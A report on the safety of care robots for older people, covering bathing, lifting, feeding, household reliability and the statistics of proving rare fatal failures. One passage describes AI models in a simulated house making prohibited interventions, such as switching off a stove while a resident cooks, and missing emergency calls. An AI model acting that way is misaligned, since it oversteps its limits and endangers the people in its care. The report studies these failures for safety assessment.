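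*Improving gesture-based interaction between an assistive bathing robot and older adults* (Werner, Kardaris and colleagues, 2020) notes that older adults tend to perform gestures rather poorly. CORDIS expected two ten-minute training sessions to raise the success rate of interactions with the robot above 80%. Nearly one command in five could still fail, which may be acceptable for asking the robot to rinse again but is far too many for telling it to stop. An emergency stop needs a large button within reach, wired so that it works independently of the software.

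Some simpler devices leave more of the job to people. *ShowerFlex* (2026) describes a shower hose that stays where a seated user puts it, leaving both hands free to hold the grab bars. This removes a common cause of falls without relying on a computer to detect or prevent them. *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities* suggests that a robotic showerhead would help with rinsing, while caregivers might still handle transfers, fall prevention and emergencies.

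Not everyone will accept a safer way of bathing. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a design workshop in which one participant preferred a shower to a bathtub, and another said it was very important to shower standing up rather than sitting.

Automatic bath machines have existed for some time. Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) names Sanyo Electric among the developers of bathing robots in Japan. *Soft Assistive Robot for personal care of elderly people* (2016) criticizes earlier automated systems as bulky, expensive and inattentive to what users wanted. Simpler systems positioned the user but didn't help with showering.

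A motorized bath seat has no robot arm that could let go of a person's shoulders, but it can still stop in the wrong place while lowering them into a full tub. It therefore needs good back support and an automatic drain as much as a robot does. Posture also matters, because a person's face is closer to the water when they lie down than when they sit up. *Bathing assistive devices and robots for the elderly*, a review by Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), sorts bathing aids by posture, which is also a useful starting point for comparing their safety.

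### Lifting

The case for lifting machines is strong because lifting people injures caregivers. *Smart Nursing Wheelchairs* cites a survey of 1,163 caregivers in which 47% reported strain injuries from their work. The lethal hazard for the person being moved is a fall onto a hard floor, which could happen if a strap slips off its hook or the machine tips over.

An ordinary powered hoist uses very little software. A caregiver puts a sling under the person, hooks it to a bar and holds down a button while a motor raises the bar. If the caregiver lets go, the hoist stops. The motor typically turns a screw that the person's weight can't turn backwards, so the person stays up if the power fails. The caregiver can then use a manual release to lower them gently.

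This design depends on a caregiver to check the straps, notice if the person is slipping, and lower them if the motor fails. The hoist's locked screw gives the caregiver time to act. A robot that lifts people without a caregiver present has to do all of this itself, even after its own computer has failed.

Other machines avoid bearing the person's full weight. Erickson and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a robotic exoskeleton helped carry someone to the bath. I-SUPPORT's chair stays under its user, so a person whose legs give way has a seat to land on. In another study, 33 older adults who normally use rollators tested a walker that helps people stand up.

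People stay on their own feet when a robot guides them as they walk. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes earlier experiments with such robots, including one in a nursing home with Pepper, a small humanoid on wheels. If Pepper's program hangs, the person can stop walking. Pepper won't drop them, though they may still trip over it.

### Feeding

A feeding robot brings a hard object close to someone's eyes and mouth. These robots commonly stop the spoon just in front of the lips and let the person lean forward, so that the person controls the last few centimeters. The Stretch 4 does something similar when it holds out a bottle with a straw.

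People who can't move their heads need the robot to put the spoon in their mouth, which is much harder to do safely. If something goes wrong while the spoon is there, freezing is a poor response, because the person may cough or have a seizure with a rigid spoon between their teeth. A soft spoon on a handle that breaks away under a small force protects them without relying on software.

With a feeding robot, choking is more likely to kill than an injury from the spoon, and it can happen even when the robot works perfectly. The food may be too dry, or the next mouthful may arrive before the person has swallowed the last one. A robot can wait for a swallow if it can detect one, and it can sound an alarm, but stopping the arm doesn't clear the person's airway. For a person who often chokes, feeding by robot is reasonable only when someone who knows how to treat choking is close by.

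Preparing food also involves knives. The caregiving robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) makes an emergency stop when the measured force exceeds a limit. Its software also constrains the robot's behavior to suit its surroundings. The researchers compared the full system with a version that had no such constraints, but for safety reasons they left that version out of the meal-preparation tests with sharp tools. This was clearly the right decision, but it ruled out the kind of comparison that would best show whether a protection prevents injuries. Such comparisons are often too dangerous to run with people.

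### The humanoids announced in 2026

Some companies promise robots that can do all of these tasks. *ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges* (2026), a press release from the Chinese care equipment maker ZuoWei Technology, introduced two humanoids in June: Tianshu, which makes the decisions, and Tianji, which works at the bedside. The company claims that together they support bathing, toileting, feeding and moving around, with safety monitoring day and night. It calls the launch a step from proof of concept to real-world deployment.

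The release contains no trial results, no count of the people the robots have bathed, and no description of what Tianji does if its program hangs while it is helping someone move. ZuoWei mentions American, European and British certifications for its range of more than 30 products, but doesn't say whether the humanoids are certified. The company also says the robots work with a care home's existing equipment, so "supporting" a bath could mean operating a bath machine. That would be far less impressive than lifting a person by hand, but probably safer.

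Lakshmipathy and colleagues write that current systems lack the safety and reliability needed for complex, sustained physical contact with people. They didn't test ZuoWei's robots, so their assessment doesn't refute the company's claims. But if ZuoWei has solved a problem that university laboratories are still working on with mannequins, it should publish the evidence. Until it does, families and care homes shouldn't rely on the announcement.

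### Who has taken part

RABBIT's test included one person with a severe disability. Most other tests of robots that touch or wash people included no one with a severe disability, or took place under closely controlled conditions.

| Source | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | 4 able-bodied people aged 18–27 |
| Liu and colleagues (SkinGrip) | 12 able-bodied adults, average age 27 |
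| du Pasquier and colleagues | 106 people aged 18–89 at the opening of a robotics center |
| Lakshmipathy and colleagues | A mannequin |
| *Embodiment Meets Environment* | 5 people per scenario, aged 20–26 |
| Zlatintsi and colleagues | Older people at two clinical sites |

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the test that came closest to a real home. Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried a robot's physical help in an empty apartment in their retirement community. They lived independently, and each had only one session. None of these tests left a frail person alone at home with the robot. Yet in Robohub's poll, almost half of the readers who answered wanted a bathing robot to work fully autonomously, without human supervision, mainly for privacy.

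It is also unclear how often a human had to step in. The RABBIT, SkinGrip, capacitive-sensing and soft-gripper papers don't mention a researcher with a stop button, though one was probably within reach, since laboratories usually keep one near a robot arm that touches people. How many times someone pressed it matters more, because seven clean arms out of eight is a good result if the robot stopped itself in the eighth trial, but a worrying one if a student had to stop it.

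If RABBIT's program hung, its sponge would rest on the forearm until the person moved their arm or somebody came. A soft shower arm might keep pouring water, which is harmless as long as a separate valve controls the temperature. In both cases, the easy task provides most of the protection, and springs or soft materials provide much of the rest. The software's force limits matter more when the program is still running but does the wrong thing, as it did when the soft hand's fingers curled. The wiping robots don't hold anyone up, so none of them has had to show that it can keep supporting a person after a fault.

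Madan and colleagues say that bathing robots will have to move people's limbs to reach hidden skin. A participant with multiple sclerosis, for example, wanted the underside of their arm clean. To wash under a limp arm, a robot must first lift the arm and hold it there, so it can no longer just let go.

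## Why is an ordinary home so hard for a robot?

In most tests of washing robots, researchers arranged the bed, the lighting and the person's arm to suit the robot. Factories do this on a much larger scale. An industrial robot typically works in a fenced-off cell where the lighting is constant and parts arrive in the same place, facing the same way. When BMW tested a humanoid at its South Carolina plant in 2025, it added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds.

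People rarely arrange a home around a robot. They leave shoes on the stairs, draw the curtains at noon and buy new rugs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot whenever they buy pans, change the duvet or move the furniture. They also explain that robots are much better at getting around buildings than at handling things because a robot can be ten centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Sliding an arm under someone's shoulders requires similar precision.

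### What a robot meets in a home

Many things in a home are out of sight, such as tablets behind the cereal or a television remote under a cushion. A blanket can hide a catheter tube, and a robot that pulls off the blanket may pull out the tube.

Soft things are hard for a robot to handle even in plain view. A mug has one shape, but a dropped towel can land in many, and its shape changes again when the robot picks it up. A laundry-folding company that works with Physical Intelligence, an American maker of robot software, says that one slightly misplaced corner can affect the final fold. People's bodies change shape too. A limp arm bends where the robot isn't supporting it, and a sleepy person may gradually slump.

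Shiny and wet surfaces interfere with a robot's distance sensors. Many robots measure distance by projecting infrared light and recording how it comes back. Clear glass lets most of the light through, and a mirror reflects it in another direction, so the robot may measure the distance to the wrong thing or get no reading. A bathroom has a mirror, a glass screen, chrome taps and wet tiles, and the robot's wheels can slip on the tiles.

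The simplest way to protect people from a warehouse robot is to keep them away from it. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows goods, works in a zone without humans. A household can't keep people and pets out of the robot's way. For *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (2024), Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues asked people at the University of Nottingham to imagine a robot that loads the dishwasher. One participant had a cat that loves to climb into the dishwasher, and another expected a six-year-old to treat the robot as a toy. If a cat runs under the wheels of a laundry robot, the robot can wait until the cat has gone. A robot carrying someone to bed would also have to stop, but it may have nowhere to put the person down.

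Users of a home care robot have little or no training, and some are confused or ill. For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), Lee, Seo and colleagues interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties. They forgot what was in their drawers, and one missed medicines when busy with something else. After watching videos of a cabinet with motorized drawers and a self-driving cart, they often wanted the machines to ask before closing a drawer or moving. One wanted to adjust the drawers' speed to avoid being startled.

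Four people are a very small sample, but their request is sensible. Asking first works less well for someone with dementia, who may say yes without understanding the question, or agree and then forget a minute later why the robot's arm is coming closer. Illness can also make the robot's information out of date. A woman who could stand on Monday may be too weak on Thursday because of an infection, and a robot that still expects her to push up with her legs will start the lift badly.

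Finally, some events won't be on any designer's list. A grandchild hangs a sock over the robot's camera, or a visitor leaves an open umbrella to dry in the bath. Each kind of event is rare, but there are a great many of them. If 1,000 different oddities could happen in a home, each once every 50 years on average, there would be about 20 a year. Designers can't test for all of them one by one, so the robot also needs a safe response to situations it doesn't recognize.

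### When the home differs from the training data

Much of the recent progress in household robotics comes from learned policies, control software trained on data to turn sensor readings into movements. Often a person steers the robot through a task many times, and the software learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar camera images.

Suppose a robot has learned to put down mugs in hundreds of homes with wooden tables. Then the family it works for buys a glass table. The robot's distance sensor measures through the glass to the carpet, so the robot lowers the mug until it hits the tabletop, or lets go in the wrong place. It fails even though its hardware works and its software hasn't changed. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, which means that the situations a system meets in use differ from those it was trained on.

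Distribution shift is dangerous because the software may give no sign of it. A learned policy produces a movement for every picture, including pictures unlike any in its training. A person who sees an unfamiliar table will probably touch it before using it, but a robot does so only if somebody designed or trained it to.

The usual remedy is to train in more varied surroundings. In an experiment in *RoboCasa365* (2026), a robot practiced 17 simple actions in simulated kitchens and then tried them in ten it had never seen. It succeeded 29.6% of the time after practicing in five kitchens, 39.6% after 25, and 44.7% after 2,500. The hundredfold increase from 25 to 2,500 kitchens added only five percentage points. Further training on 50 demonstrations of each target task helped more, raising the best score to 62.4%. A robot could practice with mugs in the owner's kitchen, but a frail person should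 not have to go through 50 practice lifts.

A change of home can also change the kind of mistake a robot makes. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated house in which an AI model controls a robot and household devices such as the stove. They tested one model, Gemma, in this house and ten others. On matching tasks, its success rate fell from 60.3% in the first house to 42.0% in the others.

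In the main test in the first house, Gemma did nothing the tasks prohibited, although it often failed to act. In the other homes, it made prohibited interventions in 15 of 174 trials. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested this. Anyone who had seen only the main test would have concluded that the model intervened too little, and might have tried to make it intervene more. Simulated homes are simpler than real ones, but these results are good evidence that passing a safety test in one home is a poor predictor of safety in another.

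People differ as much as furniture does. Erickson and colleagues trained a washcloth robot on one person's limbs, so washing a larger person could be enough to cause a distribution shift.

### How well robots do household chores

Rivière and Denain put robot tasks into five stages, from early research to full commercial use. They rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", the middle stage, meaning robots can do most of the task fairly reliably under controlled conditions. Kitchen cleaning, watering plants and taking out the trash were one stage lower. Cooking was at the bottom because robots had demonstrated only parts of it. Some could make a sandwich or grill meat, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

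The success rates behind these ratings measure quite different things. All of them come from the companies.

| Success rate | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | Folding napkins | More than 850 uniform napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with no human help |
| 95% | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Simple clothes, which vary more than napkins |
| 75% | Folding harder clothes, such as jeans | At least ten times slower than a person |
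| About 52% | Difficult challenge tasks, such as turning a key | An average across different tasks |

The napkin robot, from DYNA Robotics, has the best score and the easiest job. It failed on about five napkins in a day, which would matter little in a laundry. The other three figures are from Physical Intelligence. The company trained its general software further on the challenge tasks, which it called the Robot Olympics, so 52% is not the success rate to expect from a robot without that extra training in an unfamiliar kitchen.

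The engineer who devised the challenge had expected robots to need a sense of force for inserting keys and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says the company's robots did both with cameras alone. Care robots should not rely on cameras alone, because a camera can show that an arm is touching someone's ribs but not how hard it is pressing.

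Since Epoch's report came out in February 2026, companies have tested more robots in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence had already done so in 2025 with π0.5, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though the company admitted that it didn't always succeed on the first try. In April 2026, the company announced a successor, π0.7. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model on 14 jobs in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Each job had three to six instructions, and the researchers measured the share that the robot followed. It did much better than the company's earlier models. By this measure, though, a robot that follows five of six instructions scores 83%, even if the job remains unfinished.

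The same software, without special training for each task, did as well as the company's earlier models trained specifically for laundry. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, succeeding 80% of the time even though it had no data on folding with those arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempt with the same arms.

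Physical Intelligence's research summary *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that struggled with an appliance that was new to it. When it had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Many families could give such instructions, but someone with dementia probably couldn't.

Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes used a stricter measure, because the robot had to finish the whole chore. It succeeded in 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A comparable model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behavior succeeded in 9%. Figure had already trained the robots for these three chores elsewhere. The comparison suggests that pretraining helps, but 56% is too low for a robot that has to work unsupervised. As Gulf News notes,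 a robot in daily use would also have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

These tests took place in real homes, so "validated in lab" now understates the progress in tidying. However, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford University's finding that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Such an average depends heavily on which tasks are tested. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), one system working in simulated kitchens scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of trials, turned off the stove in 46%, and packed identical lunches in only 6%. For a family deciding whether to leave the robot alone with a forgetful cook, the stove figure matters far more than the average.

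### Why 95% is good enough for shirts

Rivière and Denain argue that in homes, robustness and the range of tasks a robot can do matter more than its speed and reliability at each task. This is reasonable for chores. Few people would pay $20,000 for a robot that only folds T-shirts, even perfectly, but many might pay that for one that does all the laundry and cleaning fairly well. They suggest that more than 90% reliability would open up a large market at about that price.

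If a robot correctly folds 95% of 20 T-shirts, one ends up crumpled. The owner sees it and can fix the mistake in half a minute by refolding the shirt, either right away or that evening.

Physical assistance has none of these advantages. A robot that lifts a woman out of bed each morning and back into it each night does 730 lifts a year. At 95% reliability, 36 or 37 of them go wrong. Even at the napkin robot's 99.4%, four or five do. Some of these failures may be harmless refusals to start, but a fall could break her hip. She would need help right away, and a second attempt at the lift wouldn't undo the injury. Dangerous failures must therefore be far rarer than any of these success rates can show.

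Success rates can also hide unsafe behavior. For example, a robot that reaches across a lit stove to fetch a towel may be counted as successful because it got the towel. ElMallah and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a test in simulated homes in which GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely. Newer models may well do better, but a high success rate alone still wouldn't show that they work safely.

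Cooking is more like care than laundry is. Rivière and Denain say it is hard partly because timing makes errors impossible to correct, and the worst failures carry real risk. They don't rate bathing or lifting. The only robots on their list that carry people are autonomous wheelchairs, such as those at Narita Airport in Japan, a task they rate as ready for pilot trials. The wheelchairs may follow fixed routes, and a passenger can usually sit safely in one that has stopped.

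For physical assistance, a wide range of abilities can be a drawback, because every new skill brings new hazards. A robot that can chop onions can also carry a knife past someone's face. A machine that does only one kind of lift, in one room, is easier to test. The room can also be made a little more like a factory cell, with a fixed seat, good lighting, no rugs, and a door that keeps the dog out.

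Cameron and colleagues describe earlier research on designing rooms for robots, and note that owners of household robots already adjust their homes to prevent breakdowns. Rearranging a bathroom is much cheaper than teaching a robot to cope with every bathroom. But the person being lifted will still move unexpectedly, and the room has to remain pleasant for them to use.

### How people judge a robot's failures

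The Nottingham researchers held four workshops in 2023, two with robotics experts and two with members of the public. Nine experts and 16 other people took part. The participants watched a robot arm stack plastic cups, then listed ways the imaginary dishwasher robot might fail. They placed each failure on a chart by how likely it was and how much it would matter. The researchers converted each position to two scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk score of up to 25.

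The workshop participants came up with 44 failures. The risk score for a robot that is unsafe around children or pets averaged 15.0, which the researchers class as catastrophic. Physical harm to users averaged 8.8, a moderate risk, although scores ranged from 5 to 15 across the four workshops. An excessive price scored higher than both, with an average of 23.3.

People thought a dishwasher robot was extremely unlikely to kill anyone and quite likely to cost too much, so their answers don't show that they would rather be hurt than overcharged. The scale also multiplies likelihood by impact. A death that seems almost impossible scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gives it the same total as a trivial nuisance that happens every day. Because the worst impact can never count for more than five times the mildest, the scale is a poor guide to safety, though it is a fair way to learn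 what worries buyers.

From these discussions, Cameron and colleagues built a taxonomy, or classification, of what happens after a failure. Most such systems classify causes, such as a software error or a broken part. The Nottingham taxonomy classifies how people respond, and it has two branches:

- If people lose confidence in the robot's performance, they adapt. They may keep their distance while it works, rearrange the room or give it fewer jobs. The company may retrain its staff or recall the product.
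- If the failure damages the relationship, people withdraw. They may use the robot only under supervision, keep some members of the household away from it, or stop using it. They may also refuse to buy from the company again.

These responses are a useful safeguard with a dishwasher robot, because an owner who has seen it smash a plate can wash up by hand. Someone who needs a robot to get out of bed can't easily stop using it or keep their distance, and may go on using it after losing trust in it. A care robot's maker therefore can't count on worried customers to stop using the robot before a serious accident.

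### Spotting danger in a room

A home robot might also prevent accidents by noticing hazards, but this is difficult because many objects are dangerous only in combination. For example, a towel that is harmless on a rail may catch fire on a stove.

Ishii, Ravankar and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan developed a method to find these combinations (*Towards Safer Homes*, 2025). They began with a Japanese government database of about 400,000 accident reports. For each object, they calculated the share of reports mentioning it that involved a fire, a cut or a fall. They adjusted the shares for objects with few reports, so that a single freak accident wouldn't produce a score of 100%.

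The software then finds the objects in a picture, measures how far apart they are, and lets risk spread from more dangerous objects to safer ones nearby. For a towel and a stove, the calculation is:

```
influence = link × (1 − distance) × (stove's risk − towel's risk)
```

The link is the share of accident reports mentioning both objects that involved a fire. Suppose it is 0.5, the stove's risk is 0.8 and the towel's is 0.1. If the towel is near the stove, at a distance of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the stove's influence is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.28. If it is across the room, at a distance of 0.9, the influence is 0.035, so the stove raises the towel's fire risk much less.

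In a test of the method, 14 people marked any dangers they saw in 20 pictures of rooms. The software agreed with the majority on whether the room was risky for 15 of the 20 pictures. It did best with cuts and less well with fires and falls, which matter more for most older people. Ishii and colleagues suggest that fire and fall risks depend on an object's state, such as whether it is burning or lying on the floor, which the software doesn't recognize.

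Another weakness is that the scores show only what kind of accident an object tends to be involved in, not how often it causes one. An object that appears in only a few reports still gets a high score for cuts if most of those reports are about cuts. Ishii and colleagues found this problem with blankets, perhaps because some reports involved needles hidden in the fabric.

The researchers haven't yet put the method on a robot, and they compared it with people's opinions of pictures, not with later accidents. It also leaves out people and what they are doing, so it doesn't measure the distance that matters most in a bath, between the bather's mouth and the water.

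A robot that notices a possible danger still has to choose the right response. In the simulated house that ElMallah and colleagues built, a smoke alarm can mean that a pan is about to catch fire, that it is already burning, that someone is frying dinner, or that the sensor is faulty. They tested six AI models on 20 household tasks. The best, Astra, scored 61.9%. In 42 of the 122 failed trials across all six models, the model did something the task prohibited, and in 16 it failed to do something necessary.

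Three of the models usually switched off the stove or the water within a second of an alarm. They gave 39 of their 40 shut-off commands before taking a picture. The researchers count it as a failure if the robot switches off the stove while a resident is cooking. That is a bit harsh, since interrupting a meal is much less serious than letting a fire start, particularly when the cook is forgetful. But residents will soon stop letting a robot control the stove if it keeps interrupting their cooking.

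Gemma's mistakes in the original house were worse for someone who lives alone. Across all the tests there, it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have. A missed call and a spoiled dinner count equally as failures, so the number of failed trials doesn't show how serious the mistakes were.

The simulation also pauses while a model works out its answer, unlike a real home. In real time, the models' median delays before intervening ranged from 5 to 89 seconds. The simulated pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, so even the slowest model has time to look before it acts. But a woman whose face has slipped under the bathwater would probably be unconscious within 85 seconds, which is shorter than the slowest model's median delay.

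## How rare must dangerous failures be, and how could anyone show it?

A person who has a bath every second day has about 180 baths a year. If robot faults killed one bather per million baths, her chance of dying that way would be about 1 in 5,500 a year. Most families with such a robot would never see an accident, and neither would anyone they know. But a million users would have 180 million baths a year, and about 180 users would die.

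The deaths might also come all at once. Human caregivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas a million robots running the same program all have the same faults. Suppose a fault in an overnight update makes the robot's arm let go of the person in one bath in 10,000. A million users have about 500,000 baths a day, so the robots would let go of about 50 people in the first day.

### Safer than whom?

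Whether one death per million baths is too many depends on how many of the same people would die without the robot. Older people in Japan drown at a rough rate of 5 or 6 per 10 million baths, which would mean about 100 deaths in 180 million baths. The robot's faults alone would cause 180, nearly twice as many. But most of the people counted in the Japanese figure can sit up by themselves, and the robot's users can't.

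Deaths under human care are harder to turn into a rate, because the Japanese figures don't include the number of baths. The 995 bathtub drownings that Tai and colleagues found in residential institutions average about 38 a year. If those institutions housed an average of a million people who each bathed twice a week, which is purely a guess, the rate would be about 4 deaths per 10 million baths. With half as many people, it would be about 7. Some residents bathe alone, so even with a correct count of baths, the rate wouldn't measure how safe bathing is with a caregiver.

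A robot's maker would probably like the robot to be compared with a tired relative. A daughter who lifts her father out of the tub after a night shift may drop him or injure her back, and a robot doesn't get tired. But the daughter knows what her father looks like when he is about to faint, and she would never leave him in the water to answer the door, as a robot might.

For drowning, the strictest test is to compare the robot with no help at all. A woman who can't sit up doesn't take baths without help. She goes unwashed, or someone wipes her with a cloth now and then. Her comfort and her skin suffer, but she can't drown, so every drowning with a robot would be an extra death.

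The fairest benchmark for a robot that holds people up in deep water is a skilled caregiver, because some of the households that buy the robot will already have good help and will cancel it once the robot arrives. A family with no help can reasonably accept more risk for itself, provided that somebody tells them how large the risk is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has given *n* baths and nobody has died. The death rate might be zero, but it might also be small enough that no death has happened yet. If the chance of a death in each bath is *p*, the highest value that still fits the record reasonably well comes from a short calculation:

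```
chance of n baths without a death = (1 − p)^n
set it to 5%:                       (1 − p)^n = 0.05
take natural logarithms:            n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so:    p ≈ 3/n
```

If the true rate of harm were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would pass without harm less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. It works for more than about 30 trials. For a test with 12 people, like RABBIT's, the exact upper bound is 22%, so a robot that hurts nobody in the test might still hurt one person in five.

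To show that a robot kills fewer than one bather per million baths, its maker needs about 3 million baths without a death. A thousand robots give 180,000 baths a year, so the test would take about 17 years. If one person died during the test, the maker would need 4.7 million baths in total, or 26 years. Even a robot that kills only one bather per 10 million baths has a 26% chance of at least one death in the first 3 million.

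A small fleet would take too long to show that it meets a stricter target. If the robot had to be ten times safer than ordinary bathing in Japan, 1,000 robots would need more than 300 years to show it. A million robots would need four months, but by then a million people would already depend on them.

Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. The bath target is about 20,000 times less strict per hour, so testing a robot is slow but feasible.

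The rule of three also ignores anything known about the robot before testing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how earlier evidence changes the number of test miles a self-driving car needs. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough, but an assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

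The method is conservative because it assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't stated. For the bath, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the robot kills at most one bather in 100 million baths. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance that its death rate is just above one in a million, because a robot only slightly worse than that limit is the hardest to detect. The odds therefore start at 9 to 1 in the robot's favor. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the test has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. This takes about 750,000 baths without a death, or four years for 1,000 robots, because the worse robot would have only a 47% chance of completing that many without killing anyone.

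The 90% confidence needs a good reason behind it before the first bath, and a company's faith in its own neural network isn't one. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety systems that work without machine learning, because engineers can check those by established methods. A drain that opens when a signal stops is one example.

### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. If the maker releases new software every month, 1,000 robots give only about 15,000 baths with each version. A month without a death then shows only that the current version causes fewer than one death per 5,000 baths.

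*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version engineers tested. Data from earlier versions of learned software is probably unusable, because nobody can explain exactly how the new version differs from the old one.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's safe driving record could still count as evidence after a software update. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass. How far the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

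| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence that the new version matches the old one, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because testing of the old version started from a stronger belief, 90% confidence that its design was extremely safe. A programmer's feeling that an update is "probably fine" is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

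Evidence of safety also weakens when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that drove safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as only about 120 summer ones. Similarly, a bath robot's summer tests would be weaker evidence of its safety in winter, when bath drownings in Japan peak.

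Makers can limit the damage by separating the software that holds a person up from everything else. They could then improve the towel folding every week and leave the bath software alone for years. This works only if the two are truly separate, which is hard on a robot with one pair of arms.

### Tests that don't wait for a death

According to Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), Michael Wagner advises testing autonomous robots in the field until errors become rare, then simulating the next million miles. He also recommends feeding a program random inputs to see what makes it crash or hang. Common causes include old data that the program treats as new and clocks that run backwards. This testing takes few resources and looks for the fault that starts the accident in the bath.

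Engineers can also cause a fault deliberately instead of waiting for one. If 1,000 robots give 30,000 baths over two months and no program hangs, that is enough to show that hangs occur in fewer than one bath in 10,000. Meanwhile, a laboratory can put a weighted dummy in a tub and hang the program 30,000 times, which takes three weeks at one test a minute. If the backup catches the dummy every time, it fails in fewer than one hang in 10,000. Together, the two results suggest that a hang would leave a bather without support less than once in about 100 million baths. Showing this through real baths alone would take 1,000 robots nearly 1,700 years.

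That is an enormous saving, but it depends on the multiplication being valid. Steam that hangs the program in a real bathroom may also stop the backup, and a test in a dry laboratory would never reveal this. The test also covers only hangs. Computer simulation can test more kinds of problems, but a simulated bather slides only in ways a programmer expected. By 2020, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven only 20 million. Zhao and colleagues count simulated miles only as far as the simulation can be trusted.

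Near misses are more common than deaths, so people can learn from them sooner. If a bather's chin touches the water in one bath in 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each give a bath every other day will record about 180 such events in a year. Engineers can study each one and fix its cause before anyone drowns.

However, the records have to distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. The distinction matters for home care robots because missing a danger in the bathroom can kill the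 person being cared for, while a false alarm only annoys the family.

It may also be unclear whether the monitor was right. If the robot raises a woman's head and she is fine, nobody knows whether she was about to slip under the water. Salako and Muhammad describe researchers who use data from just before an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In a bath, this means making detailed recordings of a naked person. Keeping only the seconds around each intervention would be a sensible compromise.

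A falling number of interventions by human supervisors is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Such trends help companies plan their testing, but Zhao and colleagues argue against using them to claim that self-driving cars are safe. The number also falls if supervisors get used to the machine and wait longer before stepping in.

### Releasing robots in stages

Traditionally, a manufacturer shows that a product is safe enough before selling the first one. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that this is practical for products that rely on machine learning. They suggest that a company might release a car whose expected safety is acceptable, even though its true safety is uncertain, if feedback from the road quickly reduces that uncertainty. A staged release limits how many people bear the risk in the meantime.

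| Robots in use | Baths in a year | After a year without a death, the rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 18 million | 1 in 6 million |

A year without deaths in one row doesn't rule out many deaths in the next. After such a year with 100 robots, a rate of almost one death in 6,000 baths is still possible. At that rate, 1,000 robots would kill 30 people the following year. The possible toll is 30 at every step because the fleet always grows tenfold. If the fleet only doubled each year, the possible toll would be 6, but going from 100 robots to 100,000 would take ten years instead of three.

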